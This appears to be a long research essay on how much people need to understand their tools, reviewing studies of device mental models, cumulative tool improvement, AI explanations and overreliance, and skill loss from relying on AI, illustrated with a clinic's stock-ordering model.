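Studying the diagram took an average of 1,141 seconds, or 19 minutes, and saved about 760 seconds of training over the ten procedures. Counting only training time, people would have had to learn about fifteen procedures, saving 76 seconds on each, to make up for the time spent studying.

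The advantage also varied by task. A week later, people who knew only the steps still got the first normal procedure right 95% of the time, compared with 99% for those who had studied the diagram. The gap was much wider when people had to use the second energy store and it had failed. That store had no light to show whether it was working. The diagram group switched to the other store every time, while the steps-only group dealt with the fault correctly 63% of the time.

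The diagram didn't help with some faults. When the weapon itself had failed, most people in both groups also tried the second store, although a light had already shown that the first was working. The diagram even misled some people. In the diagram group, 28% of mistakes came from people wrongly concluding that the device couldn't work and giving up without pressing the first button, compared with 5% in the other group.

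In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures while thinking aloud. The five who had studied the diagram took an average of 7.4 actions to find their first working procedure, which needed at least seven. Four of the other five first found a procedure that needed only five actions, but took an average of 26 to find it. By their third run through the faults, the people without the diagram had learned by trial and error to use about as few actions as the diagram group had on its second. But all five complained that the device was unreliable, three suspected the experimenters of tricking them, and one talked of throwing the machine out of the window.

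### Which knowledge helped

The diagram group had learned several things at once, including a story that may just have kept them interested. In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras (1984) separated these by dividing 30 participants into four groups. Two groups learned which control acted on which path, one with the *Star Trek* story and one without it. A third read about the weapon's imaginary physics, including antimatter and dilithium crystals, but learned nothing about the controls. The fourth received no information about the inside of the device.

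People who knew the connections tried an average of 6.3 actions in each situation, with or without the story, while people who didn't know them tried 21.0. Among the latter, those who had read about the physics did somewhat better than those who had read nothing (17.7 actions against 24.3), but the effect of the story was not statistically significant. With five people in each of these two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

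The people who did well in Kieras and Bovair's study knew what the booster was connected to but not how it worked. Kieras and Bovair concluded that useful knowledge of a device can be "very superficial and incomplete", as long as people can use it to work out what to do. They thought such knowledge would be worthless for a very simple device or a procedure the user had practised thoroughly, which is why callers don't need to understand the telephone network.

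This is encouraging for people who use opaque tools, because a learned model can be one of the parts left unexplained. The assistant could give the clinic's manager a one-page diagram of the inputs to her ordering model, such as the Monday stock count, the appointments from the booking system and the product codes from the supplier's list. If gloves disappeared from the order while the count and the appointments looked normal, she would know to check the codes. She still couldn't predict an order, but she would understand enough of the system around the model to start looking for a fault.

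Frank Halasz and Thomas Moran ran a similar comparison with a calculator in the early 1980s. According to *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a review for the US National Research Council, one group learned step-by-step sequences for standard calculations, while the other group's instructions explained how the calculator stored and moved numbers internally. The groups did equally well on standard problems, but the second did better on new ones. The review is not wholly reliable, since it also reports that Kieras and Bovair found no benefit from teaching people how their device worked, when they did find one. But its account of the calculator study fits Kieras and Bovair's view that understanding matters most when a memorised procedure doesn't cover the task.

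A working model of a tool can also fail to help people with tasks it doesn't cover. The same review describes an experiment in which Schlager and Ogden taught students to search a database. The training included either a method or a model of the system. Both sped up learning for the kinds of search they covered, and students had trouble only with searches that differed from what they had learned.

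### The wheel and the bow

Researchers who study cultural evolution have challenged the idea that people need to understand a tool to improve it. Some argue that even a traditional bow is too complicated for anyone to design from theory. On their account, people copy the bows that shoot best and keep small improvements, and after many generations they have an excellent bow that nobody fully understands.

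In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether people need to understand a tool to improve it, using French university students and a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, with a weight that could slide along each. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, then passed the last two settings and their results to the next student, in chains of five. Over 14 chains, the average descent time fell from about 29 seconds on the first student's last attempt to about 25 seconds on the fifth student's. The fastest possible time was about 23 seconds. Each student also predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first students in the chains averaged 4.6 correct predictions and the last students 4.5, so understanding had not improved as the wheels got faster.

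In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. The wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and where the centre of mass was at the start. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 32 got one that covered only one of these factors, 18 got one that covered neither, and six got one that covered both. Students with a one-factor theory mostly built wheels that fitted it. They ended up understanding that factor better than students who had inherited no theory, but the other factor worse. The theories had no clear effect on how fast the wheels improved. Derex and colleagues suggest that the gain on one factor made up for the loss on the other, and that a narrow theory would do more harm with a tool that depended on many factors, though they did not test such a tool.

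An AI assistant's explanation could have the same narrowing effect. If the assistant told the manager that her model over-ordered because of public holidays, she might spend months adjusting orders around holidays and never look at the product codes.

Critics accept that the students' theories were poor but doubt that they were working blindly. Olivier Morin of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, who was not involved in the experiment, praised its execution in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. But he pointed out that imperfect understanding is still understanding, and that the students avoided changes that would have reduced both acceleration and speed. Derex and colleagues also noticed that the students searched sensibly, and thought this had probably made the wheels improve faster.

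In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), François Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the wheel experiment and found that understanding did rise as the wheels got faster. They argue that copying alone doesn't explain the improvement and that technical reasoning, the ability to work out how objects act on each other, helps drive it. Since the two experiments were so similar, the different results may be due to details such as how researchers measured understanding. The new result also doesn't show whether better understanding led to faster wheels or the reverse, because students who see faster wheels have better examples to learn from.

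Real toolmakers seem to understand their tools partially. For *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology* (2021), Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood asked Hadza bow makers in Tanzania how a bow's design affects the way it shoots. The bow makers understood some of the important relationships but not others, so they could reason about part of the design and rely on tradition for the rest. This result supports the role of technical reasoning more than the original wheel experiment did, which Boyd had also worked on.

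### From the wheel to the stockroom

The wheel experiment shows that people can improve something without understanding it better, at least when each attempt is quick and harmless and produces an exact score. Engineers use the same process to train machine-learning models. The computer keeps changes that reduce the error, and nobody has to know why they work.

The clinic's manager would find it much harder to improve her ordering tool this way. A chain of students had 25 attempts in all. If the manager judged each change by one month's waste, 25 attempts would take more than two years, and she still couldn't trust the results. If waste varies from month to month as much as we assumed earlier, she would need 64 months to be reasonably sure of a one-percentage-point improvement. Someone who knows why test kits expire can rule out many bad ideas without trying them.

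The track also stayed the same throughout. If the experimenters had shortened it after the fifth student, a fast start would have mattered more, and a student who understood the centre of mass would have known which weights to move. Everyone else would have had to start experimenting again. The clinic faces a similar change whenever its supplier alters the delivery schedule.

The control panel is a simplified case in other ways. It had four hidden parts, each of which either worked or didn't, and its connections all fit in a one-page diagram. A large program may have thousands of parts that affect one another. Kieras and Bovair warned that a model of a very complex system might be so hard to learn that it offered no advantage. Their participants also had to remember the device for only a week, whereas the manager might not need her diagram for four years.

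### Explanations and mistakes

An assistant can explain a tool's output when someone has to decide whether to accept it, but early experiments on whether such explanations help people catch mistakes were discouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. They did better with the AI's help, but no better when it also explained its answers. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

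*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), reports five studies with 731 people in which a simulated AI helped participants find the way out of mazes. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money a correct answer earned. People seemed to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. Explanations reduced overreliance when checking them was much easier than solving the maze.

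More recent work with language models supports both findings. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested 308 people and found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. But people relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or its explanation was inconsistent. Readers can check a source, and they can recognize an inconsistency as a warning without special knowledge.

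For the clinic, "more gloves because 60 extra appointments are booked" is therefore a better explanation than a list of the model's most influential factors. The manager can count the appointments in the booking system. If she finds only six extra, she has caught a mistake without knowing anything about the calculation.

People can also catch mistakes because they know the job. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices diagnosed cancer cases with help from a predictive AI. Their answers differed from its classification by an average of 0.756 when it was wrong and 0.138 when it was right. The paper cites this as evidence that the novices had developed a mental model of the diagnostic task. Someone can have that knowledge of cancer cases without understanding the AI. A person who ignored the AI and diagnosed well would also disagree with it mostly when it was wrong. Similarly, a nurse who knows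 that the clinic uses about 50 boxes of gloves a week can question an order for 400 without understanding the model behind it.

Researchers who look only at overall accuracy can miss how explanations affect the number of mistakes people catch. Suppose the manager reviews 100 unusual orders, ten of which are wrong. Without explanations, she accepts 80 of the 90 correct orders and five of the ten wrong ones, so she makes the right decision 85 times. With explanations, she accepts 87 correct orders and eight wrong ones, so she makes the right decision 89 times but misses three more mistakes. If querying a correct order costs five pounds and missing a mistake costs 100 pounds, her errors cost 550 pounds without the explanations and 815 pounds with them.

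She would probably also feel that she understood the model better, but the experiments on zippers and bicycles suggest that this feeling is a poor guide to actual understanding. Experience doesn't reliably correct it either. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* reports that Mayer and Bayman asked students who were used to calculators to predict what would happen as they pressed a sequence of keys. Some expected the calculator to work out the result after a number key, some after a key such as plus, and some only after the equals key, though all of them could presumably use one to add up a bill.

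A test of whether an explanation has worked should therefore ask people to predict when the model will fail. The assistant could show the manager five situations, such as a missed stock count, a new delivery schedule and an ordinary busy week, and ask in which she would distrust the order. She could catch every failure by distrusting all five, without having learned where the model fails, so the test has to include situations that the model handles well.

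### Routine use, breakdown and improvement

For routine use, knowing how to operate a tool is usually enough. By Kieras and Bovair's figures, studying the diagram lengthened training by about 380 seconds overall and then made people about three seconds faster each time they used the device, so they would have needed roughly 120 uses to recover the time. Someone who places one order a week would need more than two years, so the clinic's receptionist can reasonably learn only where to type the stock count.

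When a tool breaks down, a rough understanding of its connections is likely to be worth far more than it costs. Suppose the manager spends 24 minutes a month going over the diagram of what feeds the learned model, which costs ten pounds at the earlier rate of 25 pounds an hour, and that this cuts the 20,000-pound loss from a serious failure by only 2,000 pounds. The diagram would still pay for itself if serious failures happened more often than once in 200 months, compared with once in 46 months for switching to the sheet. But the diagram helps only after somebody has noticed the failure, so the manager also needs to know roughly what a normal order looks like and which events the model can't take into account.

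How much people need to understand a tool to improve it depends on how they can test their changes. If they can safely try hundreds of versions in a simulation, as Yang and colleagues did with stock-ordering rules, they can improve it mostly by keeping the versions that do best on a good score. If results take months or conditions keep changing, somebody needs to understand why the tool works in enough detail to choose which changes to try. That person could be a specialist who serves many clinics, but the wheel experiment is a reason not to let one person's theory decide every trial. For example, if the specialist is convinced that public holidays explain the waste, somebody else should test whether the delivery schedule does.

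## Whether relying on AI erodes skill and understanding

A diagram of the ordering model's inputs helps the clinic's manager only while she remembers it, and she has little reason to look at the diagram if the model orders well for months. If she used to order by eye, she could lose that skill by relying on the model. If the assistant set up the model before she had ever placed an order, she could miss the chance to learn. Or she could still know how to judge an order but stop trying, and approve a list on Friday afternoon that she would have questioned if she had written it herself.

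Most studies measure the harm of relying on AI by taking the AI away and giving people a test. People would do badly on that test whether they had stopped trying, lost the skill, or never learned it. Someone who has stopped trying can start again the same day, but someone who has lost the skill needs practice to recover it, and someone who never had it must learn from the beginning. Most studies also test skill at a task, such as adding fractions, rather than comprehension of a tool.

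### Programmers learning a new library

The most direct evidence about comprehension of a tool comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The study involved 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also ask an AI assistant that was able to write both programs in full. All the programmers then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's main concepts, what a given piece of code would do, and what was wrong with faulty code.

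The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). The difference is about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind. The AI didn't make people significantly faster on average, but everyone who had it finished, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

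The gap was widest on the questions about faulty code. Programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors while working, compared with one for those with AI, and more of their errors came from misunderstanding Trio. Shen and Tamkin think sorting out these errors taught these programmers how the library works. That seems plausible, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question.

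They also watched recordings of how people used the assistant and sorted 24 of them into six groups.

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI check or fix the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
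| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The twelve people who left the work to the AI averaged 33%, while the twelve who asked it for explanations averaged 69%, about the same as programmers who worked without AI. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been quicker learners to begin with.

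None of the participants knew Trio before the trial, so they had no skill in it to lose. They also had little reason to learn it, since Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could. The programmers with AI noticed that they had learned less. They rated their learning lower than the others rated theirs, and some wrote afterwards that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding.

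Trio is a readable tool, since its designers meant it to be easy to use and its documentation is public. Even so, half the people who used it with AI understood little of it afterward.

### Students who learned more with AI

Other randomised trials have found that AI helps people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. They allowed half the students to use AI, and about two thirds of those did. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the control group answered 56.3% of questions correctly. The students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher, and were still 5.1 points ahead a week later. Both differences are about 0.27 standard deviations.

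Cheating may explain some of the first gain, because students in the AI group were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on that test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for at most about a third of the gain. They also found that access to AI led students to spend less of their time drafting and more reading and searching.

How students used AI mattered here too, though less clearly than in the Trio trial. Students who used AI to do the work wrote much better essays with it, by about half a standard deviation, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than the control group's. Students who used it for explanations kept most of their advantage on the knowledge test. But the groups were small, and the difference between them on the later test could easily be due to chance.

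The Middlebury students needed to remember facts and ideas, which a good explanation can supply, while the programmers needed practice, and the AI could do the work that would have given it to them. The Middlebury students also worked in a laboratory, where a student who saved ten minutes on drafting had little else to do but read. At home, the same student could stop early, so Contractor and Reyes warn that their result doesn't mean wider use of AI will raise learning overall.

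When they put their results beside 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments, the average effect on learning was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The losses often came from experiments in which AI could do the practice for the learner. In one of these, high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary version of GPT-4. They solved more practice problems than other students but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on a later exam taken without GPT-4.

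One of the positive results comes from a 2023 study in which Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues taught Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17. Half of the children had an AI system that could write code for them, and all of them had to modify some code after each program. According to Contractor and Reyes, those who had learned with AI scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on a test of modifying code a week later. The modification tasks may explain this, since a child who had pasted in a program would still have had to work out what to change.

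### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure effort separately from skill. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. A randomly chosen half worked through a series of problems with an AI system that would give them the answer if they typed "answer?". After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

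| Experiment | People analysed | Solved the last three problems (AI earlier / no AI) | Skipped them (AI earlier / no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who couldn't solve at least three of the practice problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. This rule excluded 25% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, which left more weak students in the AI group. Liu and colleagues corrected this in the second experiment by testing everyone beforehand. The gap in solved problems shrank from 16 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

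Giving up explains at most about half of the AI group's shortfall in each experiment, even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest came from wrong answers, perhaps because the control group had just had ten minutes of practice and the AI group had not.

In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 89% for those who hadn't used the AI. The three groups had done about equally well on the pretest, so prior skill doesn't obviously explain the difference, but people who choose not to get answers from an AI are probably more determined than most.

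Liu and colleagues fear that such effects could build up over months or years of daily use, but their experiments can't show whether they do. The participants were doing fractions for a few dollars, and some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the tool. A manager whose clinic was running out of gloves would have a much stronger reason to keep trying.

### Mathematics students since ChatGPT

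Evidence from ordinary coursework covers a longer period but shows the cause less clearly. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million attempts at problems on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require manipulating a plot on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% among college students, 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students, but hardly changed among ten-year-olds.

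Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at a college placement test that students can retake after practising. On supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 44%. On unsupervised tests, the same odds rose by 85%. A general decline in mathematics after the pandemic would have lowered scores on both kinds of problem, with or without supervision.

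The size of the loss is unclear. If 80% of students used to get a problem right, a 25% fall in the odds means that about 75% now do. But FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that the share of correct answers on supervised tests fell from about 80% to about 60%. The learning estimate also rests on only 6,698 answers, and the researchers measured practice time for different students from those in the placement data. Nobody observed whether any student used AI. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

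Even so, AI is the most likely explanation for a change that affects only problems students can paste into a chatbot and reverses when students are supervised. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) offers weaker support. In two university calculus classes, the correlation between homework marks and marks on a supervised final exam was only 0.27 and 0.39. Students can also copy homework from each other, so a low correlation by itself doesn't point to AI.

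Like the programmers, these students mostly failed to learn something, in their case mathematics. The results are not evidence of how well they understood ALEKS or ChatGPT.

### Doctors who already had the skill

Researchers can rarely take tools away from experienced professionals at random, so good evidence about skill loss is scarcer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025).

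At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's colon. It ran only on some days. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

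The fall may have other causes. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many colonoscopies as before. Busier doctors may have hurried, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study lacks data on how long they took to withdraw the instrument, which affects how much they find. The clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier rates had been high by chance. Five of the 19 doctors, all women, accounted for much of the decline. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be chance.

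Another of the study's results makes deskilling a less convincing explanation. When the doctors had the software, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. Such software usually helps in randomised trials, so the patients or the working conditions had probably changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that those trials may overstate the software's benefit, because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it. Zhou thinks this is difficult to support without examining each trial.

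A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they no longer had it. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

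| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from before to after in either group. Some inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. The experienced doctors did no better with the software than without it and may have paid little attention to it, so their results are a poor test of what happens to people who come to rely on AI.

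Both findings could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish doctors had probably become less attentive but kept their ability. An earlier laboratory study, which both groups cite, found that doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was marking growths for them. But the Norwegians worked without AI for months in the final period, so they might have lost some skill and recovered it through practice.

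There is also one small positive result. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the records of six doctors and concluded that those who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own.

### Pilots, accountants and drivers

Older kinds of automation have had longer to affect their users. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. According to Inside Science, the researchers varied the level of automation and introduced faults. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, reports that this was true even of those who said they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without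 a map display, working out the next step, and recognising instrument failures.

Casner explains the difference by comparing hand flying to riding a bicycle, which people can do without thinking once they have learned it well, whereas diagnosing a fault requires thought each time. The pilots' results on these harder tasks were also linked to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying, so inattention may have contributed as much as forgetting. Recognising a failed instrument is part of knowing a tool's limits, so this is one of the few results that bear on comprehension as well as skill. It is also consistent with what happened on Flight 447, where the crew had a procedure for unreliable airspeed readings and did not use it.

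Manual flying skills may be less durable than Casner's results suggest. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested how practice and training affected 126 airline pilots' fine control during a manual landing approach, and concluded that automation erodes it. The study was much larger than Casner's, but pilots who fly by hand more often may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

The clinic's manager is more like the accountants whom Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, described in 2018. They had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. Scientific American reports that by the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job. The system used no AI, so people can forget a task even when the software that does it isn't opaque.

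Rinta-Kahila also says, as many people assume, that GPS has eroded people's ability to find their way, but the measurements are less conclusive. In 2020 Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used GPS more had worse spatial memory when they navigated without it. When they retested 13 of the drivers three years later, spatial memory had declined most in those who had used GPS most since the first test. Heavy users did not seem to have taken up GPS because they had a poor sense of direction, but 13 people are too few for the result to be conclusive.

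A 2019 study of 90 ordinary young adults by Steven Weisberg and colleagues found no link between the size of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation, and the ability to learn a route. This casts some doubt on the stronger claim, made in popular accounts, that GPS may shrink the hippocampus. Those accounts often mention London taxi drivers, in whom the rear of the hippocampus is unusually large. A well-known result about internet searches has also been questioned. Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported in 2011 that difficult trivia questions made people think of computers, but a large replication project in 2018 failed to reproduce the result.

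### Will people have to work without the tool?

Testing people without AI assumes that they will sometimes have to work without it. Few people would judge an accountant by her long division. If the clinic's model is always available and always orders well, it matters little that the manager has forgotten how to order by eye.

How much it matters depends on how often the tool is missing. Suppose that AI helps a doctor find adenomas in eight more patients out of every hundred, which is the average gain across the 44 trials that Zhou cites, and that relying on it costs six patients out of every hundred on days without it, as in Poland. If *f* is the share of days on which the doctor has AI, patients are better off overall when

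8*f* > 6(1 − *f*),

or when the doctor has it on more than 43% of days. If Budzyń and colleagues are right that trials exaggerate the gain, and it is really two patients in a hundred, the doctor would need AI on more than 75% of days. A hospital that runs the software every day would come out ahead in either case.

People also need skill while the tool is working, because someone may have to notice its mistakes. Shen and Tamkin included quiz questions about faulty code because programmers have to catch errors in what AI writes, and left out questions on writing code because an assistant can easily correct the details. But they didn't test whether programmers who scored badly would miss more of an assistant's errors. Someone who can't write code with Trio might still notice that a program gives the wrong result, and might ask a second AI system to find out why.

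Losing one skill may also free people to learn a better one. Sina Rismanchian, who co-led the ALEKS study, told Jill Barshay, a reporter at The Hechinger Report, that he had used ChatGPT to polish his English until he realised that "I cannot write anymore". He stopped using it for writing but still uses it for code, presumably because he decided that only writing was worth the effort of keeping up. Similarly, the clinic's manager might use the two hours a month she saves to learn to negotiate with suppliers, which could be worth more to the clinic than her knowledge of stock control. None of the studies of AI described here measured what people learned in place of the skill they lost, so they record the losses more fully than the gains.

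This reply applies better to experienced people than to beginners. Rismanchian could already write, and noticed when he got worse. A student who has pasted every word problem into a chatbot has no earlier ability to compare with, and may later need the mathematics to learn something else. Liu and colleagues make this point about fractions, which a calculator can handle but pupils need to understand before they can learn algebra. An organisation can also overlook the problem for years if its older staff still have the skill, as Bainbridge feared would happen in automated plants.

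Most of the experiments were also short. Liu's participants used AI for about ten minutes and the programmers for about half an hour, while the Polish study covered three months. Small losses might accumulate with daily use, or people might adjust after an awkward start. The studies that cover years, such as those of the accountants and the ALEKS students, have weaker designs that make it hard to separate the effect of the tool from other changes.

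### From skill at a task to comprehension of a tool

Only the Trio trial directly measured whether people understood a tool they had just used with AI's help. Casner's finding that pilots had difficulty recognising failed instruments also concerns comprehension, but the study had no comparison group of pilots who had never used automation. The results on fractions, reading, word problems and colonoscopy concern skill at a task.

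Losing that skill can still make a tool harder to supervise, since a manager who has forgotten how many gloves the clinic normally uses is less likely to question an order for 400 boxes.

The studies give good reason to expect that people will learn little about a tool if an assistant does all the work with it, but much weaker reason to expect that they will forget what they already know. A better test for the clinic's case would follow managers who use an assistant's ordering tool for a year. Researchers could randomly give half of them the six-rule sheet and the other half the learned model, and occasionally slip a wrong order into the list. The managers would keep their tools throughout, so the results would show whether they could still catch mistakes in their actual working conditions.

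## Whether an assistant can keep people's understanding at an acceptable cost

An assistant can try to protect people's understanding without making anyone give up the better tool. It can give hints, ask people to think before it answers, or teach them what the tool has found. All of these take time, and some annoy people enough that they might switch to an assistant that just does the job.

### Hints instead of answers

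The Turkish trial in which students did worse on an exam after practising with ordinary GPT-4 also tested a chatbot designed to prevent this. The trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), involved nearly a thousand high-school students. After a teacher reviewed a topic, the students solved practice problems with their books and notes. Some classes also had a plain chatbot, GPT Base, and others had GPT Tutor, which gave hints but withheld the answer. Everyone then took an exam on similar problems without any help. The table adds each chatbot's estimated effect to the average marks of students who had neither.

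| Help during practice | Practice marks | Exam marks |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

The hints prevented the loss, but students with GPT Tutor did no better on the exam than students who had worked from books, even though they had more than doubled their practice marks. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the GPT Tutor students thought they had done better and that the students with GPT Base didn't notice they had done worse. A developer who relied on users' opinions would therefore have trouble telling which chatbot protected learning.

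GPT Tutor also required teachers to supply the solution to every practice problem, along with common student mistakes and advice on how to respond to them. GPT Base had none of this and gave the right answer only about half the time, so the trial can't fully separate the effect of hints from the effect of accuracy. Bastani and colleagues think copying caused most of the harm, since the students' most common message was "What is the answer?" Current models rarely get such problems wrong, which should make a good hint-giving tutor easier to build, but nobody can give an assistant the correct glove order in advance.

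*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) studied university students learning to write proofs. Students with earlier access to AI help got higher homework marks while they had that help, but the study found no significant difference on a later exam taken without AI.

### Making people write some of it themselves

A hint leaves part of the work to the learner. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also helps people understand a tool they have just made, which is closer to the clinic's situation than a mathematics exam is. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board. Some used a coding agent that edited their files directly, summarised its changes and let them accept or reject each one. The others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines,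 so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, even though they had been able to review every change. Experienced students understood their code better than novices in both groups. With the agent, however, novices handed in work that was just as accurate, so a manager who looked only at the finished game could not have told who understood it.

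Next, everyone had 20 minutes to add features with only the restricted chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better, apparently because it started with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had written their own code did better. So a good program can make up for a poor understanding of it, at least for one small change soon afterwards. The study didn't test whether this holds after a year of changes.

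The students who used the agent said they understood less but still preferred it because it was quick and easy. An assistant that made everyone write their own code would probably lose many of its users to one that didn't. Less demanding changes might help. Balepur and colleagues found that students understood more when the agent had written simpler code, and less when they had pasted in the instructions or accepted changes automatically. These are only correlations, but simpler code is worth trying first because it requires no extra work from the user.

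### Thinking before seeing the advice

Some designs interrupt people to make them think before accepting an answer. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions, and doctors and pilots have long used versions such as checklists. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see the advice, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds, depending on the design.

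When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately identified the right ingredient only 8% of the time. The forcing designs raised this to 27% and reduced the share who followed the wrong advice from 64% to 48%. But people with no AI got 49% of the same meals right, so even with forcing, many people did worse than they would have alone.

Across all the meals, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) and without it (56%). Since the forced group did better when the AI was wrong, it must have done somewhat worse when the AI was right, with roughly 67% accuracy compared with 72% for the unforced group. Making people think seems to have led them to reject some good advice too. That would be worthwhile if accepting a bad order is far worse for the clinic than querying a good one, but not for routine purchases of paper towels.

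Participants found the forcing designs more complex. In general, the more of the AI's mistakes people caught, the less they liked and trusted the system. The designs also helped people who enjoy difficult thinking more than others on the full task. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the easier part of the task, spotting the ingredient.

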